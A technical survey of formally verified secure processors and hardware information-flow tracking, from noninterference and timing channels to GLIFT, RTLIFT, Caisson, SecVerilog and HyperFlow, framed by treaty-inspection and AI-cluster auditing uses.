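# Formally verified secure processors and hardware information-flow tracking

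## What a security proof about a chip says

A formally verified secure processor is one whose designers have a computer-checked proof that information moves through it only along permitted paths. The proof may show that secrets never reach an outside observer, that outsiders never affect a protected computation, or both. Most of this research is for ordinary computing, where strangers' programs share a machine. For example, a cloud server can hold one customer's medical records while running another customer's code. The same kind of proof is also relevant to an older arms control problem, in which two parties who distrust each other have to rely on one device.

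In a warhead inspection, the host has a secret it will not reveal, and the inspector needs to know a single fact about that secret without taking the host's word for it. They can use a device that takes the measurement and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that the host must be confident the device leaks nothing restricted, whether by design or through a malfunction. The inspector must be confident that the light reflects a true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch. When they wrote, almost thirty years of development had produced no device that met both demands.

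The same standoff has now appeared around data centres. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) want the operator of an AI cluster to be able to show an auditor that it ran no undeclared work without revealing anything proprietary. Handing the job to a neutral third party may not help, because for international agreements there may be nobody all sides would trust with such a deep view of their AI programs, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

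A proof is attractive here because its value does not depend on who wrote it. The inspector can rerun the checker on its own computer, so it can accept a proof from the host. Both sides still have to read the theorem and find out which object it is about.

### From gates to silicon

Digital chips consist mostly of logic gates, each of which computes a simple function of a few bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Registers hold bits from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and the gates between them compute each register's next value.

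Engineers usually describe a chip at the register-transfer level (RTL) rather than drawing its gates by hand. An RTL description, typically written in a language such as Verilog, lists the registers and the logic that updates them on each clock cycle. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. A factory, or foundry, makes masks from the layout and uses them to pattern the silicon.

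Most proofs concern one of these descriptions, and something else has to connect it to the next. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, followed one small processor design through the layers and named the checker at each link. AI agents wrote the RTL and the proofs under one person's direction. A proof checker confirmed that some generated pieces of circuit met their specification. Equivalence checkers, which search for an input on which two circuits behave differently, then compared those pieces with the Verilog, and the Verilog with the netlist. In the version that Hickey submitted for manufacture on August 10, 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit registers came from the proof-checked pieces, and the other 614 came from RTL that the agents had written directly. A count like this is worth asking for when a chip is described as "verified down to silicon". Even then, nobody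 can run a proof checker on the manufactured chip.

### The instruction set and the machinery under it

A processor also has a description meant for programmers. Its instruction set, such as x86 or the open standard RISC-V, defines each instruction and what it does to the visible registers and memory. Programmers can pretend that the processor executes one instruction at a time, in order.

The hardware underneath is far messier, because it is built for speed. A cache keeps copies of recently used data nearby, so one read might take a single cycle and another twenty. A pipeline works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. When the program reaches a branch whose condition the processor has not yet computed, a branch predictor guesses the direction and the processor continues along the guessed path. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026)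 describes a design that tags every unfinished instruction with the guesses it depends on and, after a wrong guess, discards every instruction with that guess's tag.

After the processor discards a wrongly predicted path, the visible registers look as if it had never taken that path, but the cache may still hold traces of it. Many of the leaks occur because the instruction set doesn't specify what remains in caches and predictors or how long anything takes.

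### Noninterference

Suppose a circuit computes an output from public inputs p and secret inputs s, and write that output as f(p, s). The circuit satisfies noninterference if

for all p, s and s′: f(p, s) = f(p, s′).

Hold the public inputs fixed, change the secrets in any way at all, and the observer sees the same thing. Two lines of code show the difference:

    a = p + 1
    b = p + (s mod 2)

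Output a passes, but output b fails because, with p = 4, it equals 4 when s is 6 and 5 when s is 7. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula over time for circuits with registers. If two runs receive the same public inputs on every clock cycle, their outputs must agree however long they run.

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, credits noninterference to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who introduced it in 1982 and soon added a practical way of proving it. Two states of a machine count as alike if the attacker cannot tell them apart. It is roughly enough to show that one step from two alike states always leads to two alike states, because induction then covers runs of any length. Barthe also points out that noninterference is a property of sets of runs. No single run can violate it, so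 a host who watches the device behave well a thousand times learns little unless some of those runs had the same public inputs and different secrets.

Integrity uses the same formula with different labels. If s stands for the untrusted inputs and f for a trusted output, the formula requires that nothing untrusted can affect the output. The host cares mainly about confidentiality, while the inspector cares about integrity, because a hidden switch is an untrusted input that reaches the light.

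A device can satisfy both properties without being useful, as a lamp wired permanently to green does. Lau (2026) makes the same point in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, writing that "A brick does not leak secrets". So the inspector also needs functional correctness, which means that the device computes the function the parties agreed on. Lee and Kang proved that their processor design correctly implements a RISC-V instruction set for any program, any number of cores and any length of run, though they replaced the caches with an abstract model of memory. Their framework does not model clock cycles, so a design could satisfy the theorem and still leak secrets through its timing.

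### Releasing an answer on purpose

Plain noninterference is too strong for an inspection device. The light has to depend on the secret measurement, or there would be no point in measuring. The way out is declassification, a stated exception for some piece of information derived from the secret. Write d(p, s) for what the parties agree to release. The requirement becomes:

for all p, s and s′: if d(p, s) = d(p, s′), then f(p, s) = f(p, s′).

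A device might show green when a container holds at least 500 grams of some material, and red otherwise. Containers with 600 and 900 grams both give green, so d is the same for both, and every other output of the device must be the same too. A container with 400 grams gives red, so the formula allows the device's other outputs to differ from those for 600 or 900 grams.

The protection now depends entirely on d. If the inspector may pick a new threshold for each measurement, ten well-chosen questions narrow the mass down to about a thousandth of the original range, and the proof remains valid because d permits each answer. The definition of d should therefore specify how many questions the inspector may ask and who chooses them. A proof cannot determine which properties and thresholds the parties should choose. Kütt and Glaser note that the parties have to negotiate these before anyone deploys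 such a device.

Readers also have to be able to understand the exception. Lau complains that designers often attach declassification to particular wires and registers, so that a reader needs a deep understanding of the implementation to work out what information it releases. This seems a serious defect for two governments with different engineers and different suspicions, even when the proof is flawless.

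### Leaks through time

A timing channel leaks information through how long an operation takes, even when its result reveals nothing. Lau's example is a multiplier that always returns the correct product, but finishes in one cycle when either operand is zero and takes n cycles otherwise.

Suppose a program multiplies each bit of a 32-bit secret key by 3, one bit at a time. Each multiplication takes one cycle if the bit is 0 and n cycles if it is 1. Someone who times all 32 multiplications can work out the whole key, even though no product leaves the chip.

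To catch this, the formula has to treat the time at which a result appears as part of the output. The multiplier then fails, and its designer can either remove the shortcut, so that multiplication always takes n cycles, or declassify the fact that an operand was zero and leave programmers to keep secrets away from the multiplier. A leakage contract records such choices for a whole processor by specifying what the processor may reveal, through timing or otherwise, about the programs it runs. Under the usual contract for cryptography, timing may depend on which way branches go, on which memory addresses a program uses and on the operands of variable-time instructions. Careful programmers keep secrets out of all of these, but their programs can still leak if the chip's timing differs from what they expect. For example, the formally verified cryptographic library HACL* relies on multiplication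 taking constant time, and Lau notes that on some ARM and i386 processors it may not.

Butler Lampson described leaks through a system's performance in 1973. In the 1980s, the American criteria for high-security computers required formal analysis of other covert channels but exempted timing channels because analyzing them was beyond the technology of the day. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys by timing cryptographic operations. Spectre, a 2018 attack that exploits processors' guesses about branches, made the subject urgent for nearly every chip maker.

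Proving that a circuit always delivers the product within n cycles does not rule out a timing leak, because a circuit that answers early exactly when some secret bit is 0 also meets that limit. Ordinary correctness, which means that the chip does only what its specification allows, therefore does not prevent leaks wherever the specification leaves a choice open. Lau instead requires a single fixed function, chosen before anyone knows the secrets, that computes the timing from public information alone. If such a function exists, the secrets cannot have influenced the timing.

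### Three kinds of tool

With a type checker, designers mark signals as public or secret in the design's source code, and the program checks each assignment for a forbidden flow. This is fast, automatic and requires no simulation, but it can raise false alarms because local rules don't track how signals relate to one another. Fan and colleagues give an example in which c is secret, a = c AND d, b = (NOT c) AND d, and the output is a AND b. The output is always 0, since c and NOT c are never both 1. Yet a rule that examines one gate at a time marks the output as secret because a and b both depend on c. Fan and colleagues were writing about labels that travel with the data during simulation, but a type checker that uses only the labels makes the same mistake. Designers get around such false alarms by adding exceptions, called declassification. These exceptions are the greater danger, because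 the checker accepts them without warning even when they are too broad.

A model checker applies the definition more literally. The user gives it two copies of the design with equal public inputs and unconstrained secrets, and it searches for a reachable situation in which the outputs differ. If it finds one, it returns the two offending runs, which are very useful to an engineer. But a design can have too many states to search. One with 100 one-bit registers can have up to 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and Hickey's modest chip had 902 such registers. Lau observes that many of these states are redundant. For example, a person sees a queue holding one item as a single situation, but a circuit with n slots can store that item in roughly n different ways, and the checker may have to visit them all. Users often limit the search to a certain number of cycles, so it misses any leak that first appears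 after that.

In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a person or an AI system writes the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The result can cover all inputs and runs of any length, as *Rtl2lean* (2026) stresses in comparing the two approaches, and it can connect a theorem about software to a theorem about the circuit it runs on. The traditional objection was the labour required, but this is weakening quickly. AI agents wrote most of Lee and Kang's proofs, and Hickey's project took one person five weeks on consumer AI subscriptions. Existing RTL is still laborious to verify this way, so *Rtl2lean* aims to translate it into Lean automatically and uses language models to supply intermediate steps.

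A proof assistant cannot catch a theorem that means something other than what its readers suppose. Hickey writes that "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves". This matters more now that proofs are easier to produce, because the statement is the part that people still have to read. Trying to prove a theorem sometimes exposes the error. While verifying a processor, Lau found that the leakage contract had wrongly treated certain interrupt settings as secret. The processor jumps to the address stored in those settings, so an observer could learn it.

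### What both sides still have to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proved guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. For one of Lau's processors it contains the following:

- a contract of about 700 lines that defines the instructions and what they may leak
- the definition of what an attacker can observe
- simplified models of the memory and of the outside world
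- the kernel of Rocq
- a 200-line program that prints the finished design in SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language.

The list does not include the processor design itself, and this is the main attraction for a host and an inspector. They could argue over several hundred lines instead of a whole processor, and either could change the design later without reopening the argument, provided the proof still held.

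Lau's theorem covers only the RTL's behavior on each clock cycle, so it excludes power consumption, radiation and attackers with physical access. The security of a physical device also depends on the synthesis and layout tools, the foundry and whoever delivered the chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the countermeasures available between design and manufacture and found that no single one gives sufficient protection. Possible attacks include changing the chemical doping of individual transistors and substituting a different chip inside the package.

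Cankaya and colleagues cite that survey as a reason not to use a jointly trusted processor at all. In their data-centre gateway, passive optical splitters give the host a copy of every message sent to the auditor, so the host can recompute each message and confirm that nothing else was sent. This works for a device that fingerprints traffic, because the host already holds all the data and can repeat the calculation.

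## Gate-level tracking: the 2009 UC Santa Barbara processor and what followed

If an inspector may not see the data and repeat the calculation, someone has to show that secrets cannot reach the wrong output. The most direct way is to track the secrets through every gate. Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara did this for a whole processor in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (2009). They paired every wire with a second wire that carries a one-bit label, and added a small circuit to every gate to compute the label of its output. They called the method gate-level information-flow tracking (GLIFT). The label can mean "secret", for confidentiality, or "untrusted", for integrity, and the same rules apply to both.

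The UC Santa Barbara researchers tracked information at the gate level because an instruction set leaves out much of the hardware's behavior, while a gate's truth table gives its output for every combination of inputs. At that level, a copied value, a branch not taken and a delay all appear as changes on wires.

### The label rule for an AND gate

Earlier tracking hardware marked a result as untrusted whenever any input was untrusted. This never misses a flow, but it also marks results that the untrusted input could not have affected. For example, if a trusted input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is.

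For the gate out = a AND b, the labels a_t and b_t are 1 when their respective inputs are secret. An exact tracking rule comes from checking, for each combination of labels, whether changing the secret inputs could change the output while the public inputs stay fixed. This check applies noninterference to a single gate.

- If neither input is secret, the output is public.
- If only b is secret, the output is always 0 when a = 0 and equals b when a = 1. The output's label is therefore the value of a.
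- If only a is secret, the label is the value of b, by the same argument.
- If both are secret, changing them can turn the output from 0 to 1, so the output is secret.

Writing + for OR and placing symbols side by side for AND, the cases combine into

    out_t = a_t b_t + a b_t + b a_t

When a = 0, the second term vanishes, so a public 0 blocks a secret. Without this blocking, labels could only accumulate. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter whose next value depends on its current one. Under the cruder rule, a counter that becomes untrusted stays untrusted forever, even after a reset, while the exact rule lets a trusted reset set the counter to a trusted 0.

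The rule uses an input's value only when that input is public, so the labels are the same whatever the secrets are. One labelled run therefore covers every possible secret for that sequence of public inputs. In Fan and colleagues' formulation, if two runs with equal public inputs would differ at the output, the labels in either run alone will mark that output.

### Why exact gates still raise false alarms

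A multiplexer is a switch that passes on one of two data inputs, A or B, depending on a selector S. Designers can build it from two AND gates, an inverter and an OR gate:

    Y = (A AND NOT S) OR (B AND S)

When A and B are both a public 1 and S is secret, the output Y is always 1, so it reveals nothing about S. But each AND gate combines a public 1 with a secret, so its output is labelled secret. The OR gate then receives two secret inputs, so Y is also labelled secret.

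As with c and NOT c earlier, the false alarm occurs because the OR gate's rule doesn't account for its two inputs always being opposites. With two public 0s in place of the 1s, there is no false alarm, because each 0 forces its AND gate to output 0 whatever the selector's value.

Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design*, avoid the error by treating the multiplexer as one block with its own rule:

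    Y_t = (the label of the selected input) + S_t (A_t + B_t + (A ≠ B))

A secret selector now matters only if the data inputs differ or one of them is secret. For two public 1s, Y_t is 0.

Treating the whole chip as a single block in the same way is impractical, because the 2009 processor had 769 bits of state outside its main memories and its truth table would have about 2^769 rows. Exact tracking is also hard in general, whatever the method. Given any logical formula F over some inputs x, one can add an input s, build the circuit s AND F(x), and label every input secret. The output depends on the secrets exactly when some choice of x makes F true, so an exact tracker would decide whether any given formula can be true. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. For programs with unlimited memory, no exact method exists, because it would have to determine whether arbitrary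 programs halt.

Practical tools therefore track small blocks and accept some false alarms. Hu, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *Imprecise Security*, go further and deliberately use cruder rules, trading tracking quality for simpler logic. All these approximations may mark harmless wires, but they never clear a wire that a secret can affect.

### A processor that contains its labels

Adding labels to an ordinary processor would be nearly useless, because one untrusted value soon marks everything. Consider three lines of a program in which X is untrusted:

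    if X = 0, skip the next line
    R1 := 1
    R2 := 1

The branch feeds X into the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so the program counter becomes untrusted. It stays untrusted because each of its values depends on the last. It also determines which register the processor writes to, so soon every register is untrusted, and perhaps all of memory. A programmer would expect R1 to become untrusted and R2 to stay trusted, but the mark on R2 is correct because X affects when R2 receives its 1.

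Loops are worse, because if a loop sets the first X entries of a list to 1, the entries left at 0 also reveal something about X, as does the time the loop took. Similarly, when a program stores a value at an untrusted address, any memory cell might have been the target, so all of them are labeled untrusted.

Tiwari and colleagues designed an instruction set that replaces conditional branches with predicated execution, in which each instruction carries a one-bit condition. The processor goes through every instruction in order, and the condition determines whether the destination register is written with the new value or with its old value again. The program counter only counts upwards. An untrusted condition marks the destination register as untrusted whether the condition is true or false. It marks no other register, because trusted 0s at the other registers' AND gates block the label.

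A loop must run a fixed number of times, which is written into the loop instruction. A program can use conditions to switch off the remaining iterations, but the processor still steps through them. Loads and stores may use only a fixed address or a fixed address plus a loop counter.

This last restriction is expensive. To look up one entry in a table of 256, a program has to step through all 256 and keep the one it wants. The encryption standard AES does many such lookups, and the effect shows in the number of instructions executed. Tiwari and colleagues compared their processor with Nios, a commercial design:

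| Program | Nios | 2009 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol controller | 441 | 3,322 |
| Bubble sort | 20,621 | 30,358 |
| RSA encryption | 44,880 | 39,297 |
| AES encryption | 12,807 | 1,082,207 |
| MD5 hash | 1,226 | 1,431 |

AES needed about 85 times as many instructions, while RSA needed slightly fewer. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers wrote the programs for their own processor by hand and compiled the others from C. Still, the design handles regular arithmetic far better than table lookups. It would therefore suit an inspection device that only adds up detector counts and compares the total with a threshold.

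The UC Santa Barbara researchers built the processor on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. The tracking circuits increased its logic by 70% and lowered its clock speed from 131 to 129 MHz, and every bit of memory needed a second bit for its label. They described the result as "bigger, slower, harder to program, and computationally less powerful". In return, no program or timing trick can make the chip label a result as trusted if untrusted data influenced it. This guarantee does not cover power measurements, radio emissions, tampering with memory or untrusted hardware components.

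### Checking the design before building it

Labels built into a chip reveal a leak only during the run where it happens, which for a host could be in the middle of an inspection. In 2011, Tiwari, Oberg and colleagues moved the tracking to the design stage in *Crafting a Usable Microkernel, Processor, and I/O System*. They also wanted to bring back branches, a pipeline and a cache, and to run programs of different trust levels on one machine indefinitely.

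Their design gives each program a time slot and a memory region. Before handing over control, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) sets a timer and the memory bounds. During its slot, an untrusted program can branch and stall freely, and labels spread through the program counter and the registers. When the timer expires, a multiplexer controlled by trusted signals loads a trusted address into the program counter. Gate-by-gate tracking handles this correctly because a trusted 0 blocks the untrusted input. A trusted register also fixes which part of the cache each program can use. Switching programs always takes 37 cycles because the kernel's code has no branches and has its own part of the cache.

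To check this, Tiwari and colleagues replaced every gate with one that accepts three values, 0, 1 and * (unknown), and also carries a label. An AND gate with a 0 on one input still outputs 0 when the other input is *. They filled in the kernel's scheduler, its switching code and the memory bounds, 3,264 bits in all, and left the rest of the machine's 133 kilobytes of state, more than 99% of it, as *. One simulated pass through the kernel's schedule therefore covered every program that could be loaded and every input it could receive. The pass produced no forbidden label and ended in the state where it had begun, so the simulation proved that later passes could not produce a forbidden label either.

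Preparing the enlarged design took 14 hours, compared with 7 minutes for the plain one, and the simulation took a few seconds. The finished processor contains no tracking logic. It uses 5,756 of the FPGA's logic cells and runs at 99 MHz. The same processor with labels built in would need 23,956 cells and twice the memory, and would run at 55 MHz.

The proof covers one schedule and one set of memory bounds, so changing either requires running the check again. It also relies on the correctness of the program that rewrites the gates. Tiwari and colleagues say the three-valued method can be formally proved sound, but they do not include that proof.

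A more important limit for inspections is that Tiwari and colleagues found bit-level tracking too coarse to enforce rules about which data a program passes on. Their prototype, modelled on an aircraft's computer, includes a guard program that passes data from the trusted side to the untrusted side. Tracking can confirm only that no data moves the other way. The light on an inspection device has the same problem, because correct tracking must mark it as secret whether it shows one agreed bit or leaks the entire measurement by flickering. Tracking can clear every other output of the device, but the light needs a proof that accounts for the declassification.

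### From gates to RTL operators

Netlists are large, and synthesis tools share circuitry in ways that create more of the false alarms seen in the multiplexer. Ardeshiricham and colleagues therefore attached labels one level up, to the operators of the RTL description, such as additions and if-statements. Their tool, RTLIFT, reads ordinary Verilog and adds the label logic in Verilog, so engineers can use their existing simulators and verification tools and don't have to rewrite the design in a special language such as Caisson. Once the design passes, they discard the label logic and manufacture the original.

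RTLIFT offers an exact rule for each operator and an approximate rule that takes less computation. In a test where several devices shared one bus, each with fixed time slots, the approximate rule was enough to prove that no device could affect when another got access. Ardeshiricham and colleagues then divided the devices into two groups, with fixed slots for each group and turn-taking inside it. The approximate rule wrongly reported a flow between the groups, and only the exact rule proved them isolated.

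RTLIFT made verification faster than gate-level tracking did, but by varying amounts. On a 32-bit circuit for RSA encryption, a commercial verification tool took a little over two minutes for each of two checks with RTLIFT's labels, and just over ten with gate-level labels. One check exposed a timing channel, because the secret key influenced the signal that marks a result as finished. On a 128-bit circuit, each check took less than ten minutes with RTLIFT, while gate-level tracking hit the one-hour limit. The advertised speedup of more than five times comes from AES circuits with planted leaks, where RTLIFT took about one minute and gate-level tracking almost seven. Those gate-level times come from an earlier paper, so the computers may have differed.

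The reported gains in precision look larger than they are. Ardeshiricham and colleagues give gate-level tracking a false positive rate of 36.6% for a 16-bit multiplier, but they calculated this by dividing the number of surplus marks by the number of simulated inputs. Gate-level tracking marked an average of 30.7 output bits per input and RTLIFT marked 30.3, so only about 1% of the gate-level marks were surplus. The multiplier's tracking logic did shrink, to 27% of the gate-level version's area.

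Labels in the chip still have the advantage that they follow any program loaded later, and a device could block a marked output as soon as it appears. Labels used only during design add nothing to the finished chip, so an inspector has less circuitry to examine, but the assurance they provide depends on how much of the chip's behaviour the check covered.

### Testing a commercial-grade chip: OpenTitan

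OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, a chip that stores a machine's keys and checks the software it starts. One of its blocks controls a memory that can be written only once and holds several encrypted secrets. Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, tracked the key that encrypts these secrets. The key should not influence anything outside the block. They graphed the block's 11,579 registers and the 32,084 possible information flows between them, then ran one of OpenTitan's short routine tests with labels from Radix, a commercial tracking tool.

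The block has 19 output ports. The graph contains no path from the key to six of them, so if the graph is complete, the key cannot reach those six under any inputs. Two more ports also never received the key's label in the simulation, but this is much weaker evidence, because a path to each of them exists and a different test might send the label along it.

The label reached the remaining 11 ports. This was probably unavoidable for some of them, because data that the block decrypts with the key depends on the key. An engineer has to decide which of the labeled ports matter.

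At least one flow in this block did matter. Meza, Restuccia and colleagues also used Radix on the block in *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust* (2023). According to UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face*, the tracking exposed a weakness in an encryption circuit, which led to a new entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software flaws in April 2025. The entry describes circuits that send intermediate results of an encryption to their outputs. The researchers reported the problem with a proposed fix, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch, according to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025). Rizzo and Oberg write in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that conventional functional testing can miss the kinds of problem they found. Oberg works for the company that makes Radix, but the point is sound, since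 a circuit that leaks intermediate values still encrypts correctly.

### Faster tracking in 2026

Simulation with exact labels is slow. Fan and colleagues measured the overhead on BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order. CellIFT, a leading tool with exact rules for each building block, made the largest version of BOOM 5.81 times as large and its simulation 144 times slower.

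Rules that take little computation don't solve the problem by themselves. When Fan and colleagues marked every output that had a marked input, false alarms became so common that checking them took over 70% of the running time. On average across six processors, simulation was 67 times slower than without labels, compared with 35 times slower for CellIFT.

Their tool, CEGAR-T, starts with rules that take little computation and makes them exact only where necessary. When a label reaches the output, the tool first repeats the run with exact rules. If the label still arrives, a solver searches for different secrets that would change the output. If the alarm is false, a second solver looks for the smallest set of blocks whose rules need improving, and the simulation continues with those improvements. In the smallest version of BOOM, nearly all of these blocks were multiplexers.

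This reduced the average slowdown from 35 times to 1.8 times and the average size from 5.6 times the original to 1.4 times. Part of the speedup comes from CEGAR-T's use of one label per word of data, whereas CellIFT uses one per bit. Word-level labels with exact rules reduce the slowdown to about 6 times, and the selective rules account for the rest. Coarser labels can also cause false alarms when a word mixes secret and public bits, although Fan and colleagues encountered none.

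They used the tool to test whether the values in a processor's registers can affect when instructions finish in programs that use only instructions supposed to take constant time. Each processor ran 200,000 random programs of 50 instructions, and they found no real leaks. Because of how labels work, each run covered all possible register values, but only one sequence of instructions. The tests could therefore have missed a leak that needs an unusual sequence or more than 50 instructions to develop.

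## Hardware languages that reject leaks: from Caisson to HyperFlow

Simulation with labels can miss a leak that occurs only after an unusual sequence of instructions. A security-typed hardware language puts the labels in the source code instead. The designer gives every register and wire a level, such as public or secret, and the compiler rejects the design if any line could send information where its level doesn't allow. This check doesn't depend on running the circuit with particular inputs, so a design that passes is safe for every program and input.

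### The rule for an assignment

An expression takes the highest level of any value in it, so a public number plus a secret number is secret. An assignment x := e must satisfy

    level(e) ≤ level(x)

A public value may enter a secret register, but a secret value may not enter a public one. Similarly, for integrity, a trusted value may enter an untrusted register, but not the reverse.

On its own, this rule misses leaks through conditions. Take a secret input s and a public register r:

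    input s : secret
    register r : public
    r := 0
    if s = 1:
        r := 1

Both assignments pass because they use constants, which are public, yet r always ends up equal to s. This is an implicit flow. Labeling r only when the last line executes would not be enough, because when s is 0 that line does nothing, and the unchanged 0 in r still reveals s.

The checker therefore also keeps track of the conditions around each line, and requires

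    max(level(e), level(conditions)) ≤ level(x)

On the last line the condition is secret and r is public, so the design doesn't compile. The same rule catches timing leaks, because an RTL description specifies what happens on every clock cycle. If r signals that a multiplication is finished, a multiplier that finishes early when a secret operand is zero breaks the rule, because a secret condition determines when r changes.

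The checker therefore raises some false alarms, as with the multiplexer. If both branches of a secret condition set r to 1, it still rejects the design.

### Caisson: one pipeline for two levels

Li, Tiwari and colleagues (2011), in *Caisson*, encountered this kind of false alarm in a circuit that gives untrusted programs a time slot. A trusted state sets a timer and hands control to one of several untrusted states, which subtracts 1 from the timer each cycle and returns control when it reaches 0. The checker flags this because the timer is a trusted register and untrusted states are writing to it. If one state subtracted 1 and another subtracted 2, the timer would depend on which of them had run. They all subtract 1, but the checker applies its rule to one line at a time, so it can't detect this.

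Caisson, a language for describing hardware as state machines, lets the designer move the shared subtraction into a trusted parent state. The parent always runs before the active untrusted state, so the checker now finds a trusted state writing to a trusted register.

Building two processors is the simplest way to separate trusted and untrusted work, but it is often too expensive. Li and colleagues point out that even the Boeing 787's control network shares a physical bus with the passengers' network. In Caisson, a designer can write a state once and pass it different registers. The checker makes sure that the state is safe at every security level those registers may have, and the compiler produces a single circuit that switches between the registers.

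Li and colleagues used this to build a 32-bit processor with a four-stage pipeline and a data cache. The trusted and untrusted sides each have their own program counter, registers, memory and part of the cache, but they take turns on the same pipeline and cache controller. The design took 724 lines, compared with 709 lines of Verilog for an unprotected version based on the commercial Nios processor. Li and colleagues also added gate-level labels (GLIFT) to the unprotected version, and compared all three:

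| | Unprotected | Caisson | Gate-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area, without memories | 1 | 1.35 | 3.34 |
| Length of a clock cycle | 1 | 1.46 | 2.63 |
| Power | 1 | 1.09 | 2.82 |

Each side can also use only half of the memory and cache. The comparison slightly favors Caisson because the gate-level labels are built into the chip. The UC Santa Barbara group's design-time method also avoids that overhead, but its proof covers only one kernel with one schedule, while Caisson's covers any software.

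Li and colleagues sketch a proof on paper that Caisson's core language enforces noninterference, including in the timing of every visible change. A host and an inspector who relied on this proof would still have to trust the type checker and the compiler that turns Caisson into Verilog.

### Labels that depend on run-time values

Each register in Caisson has a fixed security level, so the processor needs two sets of registers. Existing designs also have to be rewritten in Caisson, which *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) calls impractical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues addressed both problems with SecVerilog (*A hardware design language for timing-sensitive information-flow security*, 2015), which adds security labels to ordinary Verilog and lets a label depend on a value in the running circuit.

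Suh and Myers, in *Language-Hardware Co-Design for Practical and Verifiable Information Flow Control*, give an example from a cache with a public half and a secret half. Simplified, the labels are:

    tag0   : public
    tag1   : secret
    way    : Par(way)
    tag_in : Par(way)

Here way selects a half of the cache, and Par turns 0 into "public" and 1 into "secret". The wire tag_in can thus carry public data on one cycle and secret data on the next. The checker accepts these two lines:

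    if way = 0: tag0 := tag_in
    if way = 1: tag1 := tag_in

On the first line it can assume that way is 0, so tag_in is public. Without the condition, the assignment to tag0 would fail, because way might be 1. An automatic solver checks this by searching for values that would break the rule. Andrew Myers, one of SecVerilog's designers, reported that checking a complete processor with the MIPS instruction set took two seconds, according to *Reasoning compositionally about security* (2017).

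A change of label can itself cause a leak. Suppose a register labeled Par(way) holds a secret when way switches from 1 to 0. The secret stays where it is, but the register now counts as public. *Towards a Flow- and Path-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis* (2017) lists such "implicit declassification" among the new difficulties that changeable labels create. One remedy is to clear the register whenever its label changes from secret to public.

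Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues applied the approach to a simplified multicore version of ARM's TrustZone in *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis* (2017). TrustZone, which the verified monitor Komodo also relies on, divides a machine into a secure world and a normal world. They had to extend the type system, for example so that each entry in an array could have its own label. They describe the programming effort as modest. They found that the checks detect several flaws known from commercial processors, which is better evidence than a clean design passing because it shows that the rules catch mistakes professional engineers make.

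### HyperFlow: a full RISC-V processor

In *HyperFlow*, Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues (2018) worked on a processor with the features that an operating system needs. They started from Rocket, an open-source RISC-V design with branch prediction, virtual memory and a floating-point unit. Rocket's designers used Chisel, a language for generating hardware, so the HyperFlow researchers created ChiselFlow, a version of Chisel with security labels. Designers label only the inputs and outputs of each module, and the compiler infers the labels inside.

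Every running program has a current label, which limits the secrets that may affect its timing. When the processor moves to a less secret label, it drains the pipeline and clears the caches, the branch predictors and the stored address translations. Every multiplication takes as long as the slowest case. The design would not compile without measures like these.

Some of the leaks surprised the designers, including one from a small buffer that holds writes until the cache is free. When the buffer fills up, the processor stalls, so a program could learn from its own delays what an earlier program had written. The processor now empties the buffer before it lowers the label.

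Register labels can themselves leak information. HyperFlow's designers had expected the hardware to update a register's label after each instruction, as earlier tracking processors do. But labels are public, and the timing of an update depends on what the program is doing, which may be secret. HyperFlow programs therefore have to change labels with explicit instructions.

On an FPGA, HyperFlow needs about 17% more logic than the original Rocket and 50% more block memory, mostly for storing and comparing labels. Both designs met the target clock speed of 25 MHz. Over eight benchmark programs, HyperFlow averaged 12.4% more cycles per instruction. Sorting slowed by less than 1% and a multiplication test by about 70%.

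Each benchmark ran under a single label, so these figures leave out the slowdown from clearing the caches when the label changes. Ferraiuolo and colleagues expect this slowdown to be small because an ordinary system switches programs only every few tens of milliseconds. They exclude physical tampering and leaks through power use or radio emissions. *SpecVerilog* (Zagieboylo, Sherk and colleagues, 2023) adapts this family of languages to processors that execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed.

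*SecChisel Framework for Security Verification of Secure Processor Architectures* (Deng, Gümüşoğlu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar framework, which adds labels to Chisel and checks them with a solver. The labels and exceptions added 17 lines to a 1,097-line AES encryption unit. Deng and colleagues planted three malicious circuits that output the key. One was triggered by a special input, one by a counter reaching a certain value, and one by several inputs in a particular order. A simulation would probably never have triggered them, but the checker found all three because it searches for a path from the key to the output, regardless of the trigger.

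### The exceptions

The AES unit also shows the weak point of these languages. Encrypted data depends on the key, so the checker marks it as secret and rejects even a design that doesn't leak the key. Deng and colleagues had to declassify the output. They justified this by the strength of AES, which the checker doesn't take into account.

Once a design contains such an exception, a careless or malicious engineer can put other things into it:

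    out := declassify(if input = trigger then key else ciphertext)

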